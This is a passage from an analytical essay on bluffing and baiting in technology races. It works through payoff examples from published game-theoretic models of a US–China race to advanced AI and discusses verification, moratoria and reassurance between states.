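Suspicion raises c if it leads the state to re-estimate the cost of matching. A rival that chooses the field will probably choose one where it is strong, and it may already have planned its next move, so matching once may lead to further spending. The state might also have spent the money on something the rival fears more. If these considerations raise c from 60 to 90, the threshold for matching rises from 0.42 to 0.67 when L is 200, but only from 0.08 to 0.13 when L is 1,000.

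The two mistakes are also unequal. Matching a bluff wastes 60, but if L is 1,000, a state that wrongly suspects a bluff and relies on a weak counter ends up 550 worse off than if it had matched. Leaders who fear a very large loss will therefore tolerate many false alarms, as Soviet leaders did when they copied the American space shuttle.

A state often does better to find out more before choosing. If p is 0.5 and matching is otherwise the best response, a reliable test would let the state spend 60 only when the threat is real, cutting its expected cost from 60 to 30. The test is therefore worth up to 30, provided the answer arrives in time. Velikhov's group provided roughly this kind of test for the Soviet Union after Reagan's speech.

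Waiting is less attractive if the rival might win in the meantime. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that investors normally delay when a technology is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this by modelling AGI as a race in which each side fears that the other will move first. A state trying to bait its rival into overspending would want to create that fear, because a rival that thinks it has no time will not stop to check whether the threat is real.

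### When a bluff pays

For the baiter, a successful bluff pays only if

harm from the rival's spending > cost of the bluff + danger from what the rival builds.

The rival's waste, the cost of the bluff and the danger from whatever the rival builds all have to be measured by what they are worth to the baiter, which is why Schelling distrusted simple counts of the enemy's costs. Suppose the rival spends 60 and the baiter values each unit of that waste at 0.3, for a gain of 18. If the bluff costs 5, it is worthwhile as long as the danger is less than 13. If there is only an even chance that the rival takes the bait, the danger has to be less than 8.

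A state that wants to lure a rival into overspending will find it hard to choose a suitable technology. The rival may succeed in building anything that is possible, which was the flaw in Operation Shocker's false reports about nerve agents. But if the technology is impossible, the rival's own scientists may notice. The ideal lure looks feasible and frightening for years and then turns out to be useless, and there can't be many such technologies.

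Khrushchev's boasts about missiles show how badly a bluff can go. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, think he hoped to convince the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. If so, he was trying to discourage American spending, and the build-up that followed is not a case of failed bait. The danger term is still the same as it is for bait, and it was enormous in this case.

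Real programmes such as the American bombers avoid the cost of a bluff if the state would have bought them anyway. A state with a real weapon may even gain if its rival believes the weapon is bait, because the rival may then not match it. A government should therefore be suspicious of evidence that it is being baited, especially evidence from the rival.

### What the AI models leave out

Most researchers who model a race to advanced AI ignore the possibility that one side is luring the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) and work by Emery-Xu and colleagues examine how much safety competitors give up for speed. Three other works examine whether racing is in a state's interest: *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) and *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*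 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) looks for conditions under which both sides would stop. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how a country about to win could reassure the others.

| Model | Deception | Unequal costs or positions | Asymmetric response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No, only ignorance | Unequal capability, no cost of spending | No |
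| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Secret capabilities, but no false messages | Unequal capability, no cost of spending | No |
| Katzke and Futerman | Secret cheating on an agreement | No | Sabotage and attack discussed, but not in the payoffs |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Mistaken perceptions discussed, but not in the payoffs | No | Sabotage, theft and deterrence discussed, but not in the payoffs |
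| Abraham and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | No | Unequal capability, no cost of spending | No |
| Patell and Guest | Yes, about intentions | Yes, only one side gains the advantage | Only preventive war |

The missing features matter, because adding them changes several of the conclusions.

### Trading safety for speed

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that ruins everyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

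In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the probability of disaster is 33 percent. If both know everything, it rises to 42 percent, because teams that learn they are close in capability reduce safety to win.

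False information can be even worse. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. Suppose the other team baits the leader with a bluff that convinces it the lead is only 0.1. The leader then cuts its safety to 0.2, and the probability of disaster rises from 20 to 80 percent. Because the bluffer values its rival's success at 0.5, its expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Only a team with an enmity of 1, which gets nothing when its rival wins, loses nothing from such a bluff.

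The model also doesn't include an option for teams to stay out of the race. If the weaker team could credibly withdraw, the leader would have no reason to hurry and would choose full safety. The weaker team would then receive 0.5, more than the 0.4 it gets by competing, even though withdrawing saves no money in this model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. A number they call decisiveness sets how much the higher score helps. If one of two equal states cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 percent when decisiveness is 1, and to 73 percent when it is 10. Risk therefore usually rises with decisiveness. They also find that the earlier result, that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy, holds only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise openness helps,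 because states that discover a wide gap compete less.

States in this model can keep secrets but can't lie. If they could, the most useful lie for a baiter might be to exaggerate how decisive a small lead would be. Even a rival that knows exactly how far ahead it is will rush if it believes that the smallest lead decides everything. The belief in Washington that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage was roughly of this kind, although American companies did far more than Beijing to spread it.

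A weak rival may not take the bait. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models risky technology races, finds that a laggard that is not very capable holds back from using a dangerous technology until it has caught up with the leader.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think an AI race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman reject this description for superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, but argue that a race could therefore provoke a pre-emptive attack, end in a loss of control over the AI, or give the winning project enough power to overthrow its own country's democracy.

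They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to refrain as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so they say inspections of an agreement need not be perfect.

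The result depends on both sides having the same payoffs. If one state expects a payoff of 9 from racing alone, perhaps because it is far ahead and confident of keeping control, it needs to be at least 50 percent sure of its rival's restraint before it will hold back. Doubt can also spread, since a state that thinks its rival doubts it may race for that reason.

Bait changes the game more thoroughly. Suppose a state privately knows that superintelligence is impossible and wants its rival to waste money on it. Its best outcome is to refrain while the rival races. It would gladly promise restraint, but it would not want inspectors, because they would find its laboratories idle and the rival would then spend less. Verification therefore protects against bait as well as cheating, and a state that offers intrusive inspections of its own AI projects is probably not baiting anyone.

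A good counter would make trust unnecessary. If it gave a state a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0 for refraining while its rival raced, refraining would be the state's best choice whatever its rival did. But Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive advantage, which by definition leaves no good counter. Anyone who recommends an asymmetric response to superintelligence must therefore believe that the advantage would not be decisive. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a response of this kind for the United States. They want it to make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, instead of concentrating on winning the race.

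Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both refrain, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. A rival slightly behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres, and the winner might need a much larger lead than it could ever get.

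They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. With these numbers, racing is as good as refraining if the rival refrains and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, and they argue that cooperation brings further benefits. If those benefits raised the payoff of joint restraint from 3 to 4, a state would refrain if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same.

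The case for waiting is stronger if costs are unequal. A follower that can steal or imitate the leader's model pays much less than the leader did, and it can see whether the technology works before it pays anything. Waiting is then also a cheap defence against bait. The leader is worse off because it pays full price for technology that others can copy.

Abraham and colleagues give an exact condition for a prisoner's dilemma. A country's gain from accelerating alone is the increase in its chance of building AGI first, multiplied by the difference between the rewards for coming first and second. If this gain is larger than the shared risk from hasty development, both countries accelerate. If it is smaller, mutual restraint is also stable. For example, if accelerating alone raises the chance from 50 to 70 percent and the difference in rewards is 60, the gain is 12, so mutual restraint is stable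 when the shared risk is above 12.

In this model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, since the shared risk is already there and accelerating costs nothing extra. Assuming no extra cost is odd for a race that costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Suppose instead that accelerating costs 8, the shared risk is 3, and no country suspects a trap. A country that sees a difference of 60 between first and second place gains 12, which exceeds the cost, so it accelerates. A country that sees a difference of only 30, perhaps because it cares more about using AI than about inventing it, gains 6, which is less than the cost, so it refuses even though its rival is racing.

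That refusal is fragile. Abraham and colleagues also consider returns that arrive before AGI, and if these covered accelerating's cost of 8, both countries would accelerate. They leave unequal payoffs and incomplete information to future work. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds accumulating risks to a related series of games and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

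### Pauses and promises

Roussel and colleagues give each country two choices, to pause or to race with a 15 percent risk of losing control. If neither country is ahead, the winner takes everything, and the technology is fairly predictable, their formulas imply that a country should pause if its rival does once the harm from losing control exceeds 1.6 times the gain from winning safely. Once the harm exceeds 8.9 times the gain, it should pause even if its rival races. Between those values, each country will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

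These formulas also leave out the cost of racing. If racing costs a tenth of the prize, the first threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Fear of overspending would therefore strengthen the case for a moratorium, even among leaders who think the danger is modest.

When the countries are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races, which the paper calls "Subversion". Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both race or both pause, and the harm is 2. The leader should pause even if the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard should race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent.

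Roussel and colleagues assume that both countries know the true harm. If they could disagree, a country might exaggerate the danger to make its rival stop, which is the reverse of baiting and close to what Kelly accuses China of doing. The remedy for both is to check that the rival has also paused, so that a country doesn't have to trust its rival's statements about danger. Roussel and colleagues are optimistic about a moratorium because they see signs that governments are taking the danger more seriously. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked.

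Patell and Guest come closest to modelling deception. In their games, the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival must decide whether to start a preventive war. The United States may be restrained or aggressive, and the rival can't tell which. Spending money to look peaceful doesn't help, because an aggressive United States has even more to gain from avoiding war and would spend just as readily. A promise works only if the penalty for breaking it is very large, greater than the gain from domination. Patell and Guest consider arrangements such as keeping American AI chips in a country that could destroy the chips.

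Even a sincere promise may not last, since an aggressive government can replace a restrained one. The rival can only wait or fight a preventive war, and it should wait only if the probability of such a change is less than the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. If the loss would be 20 from war and 100 from domination, the rival can tolerate a 20 percent chance of the change. An asymmetric response that halved the loss from domination would raise that limit to 40 percent, making preventive war less tempting.

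Doubt about the capability also makes war less likely. Patell and Guest note that a rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use one aggressively. If the rival gives each a 50 percent chance, assuming the previous ones hold, the chance of being dominated is only 12.5 percent, which is too low to justify war.

The same reasoning applies to a state that wants to prove its programme is not a bluff. Heavy spending is weak proof, because a baiter will also spend heavily if it expects the rival to waste even more. A working demonstration is much stronger proof, since a state without the technology can't provide one. Sputnik convinced Americans in a way that Khrushchev's boasts could not. But a demonstration shows only that the capability exists, so the rival still has to judge how much harm it could do and whether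 there is a cheaper answer than building the same thing.
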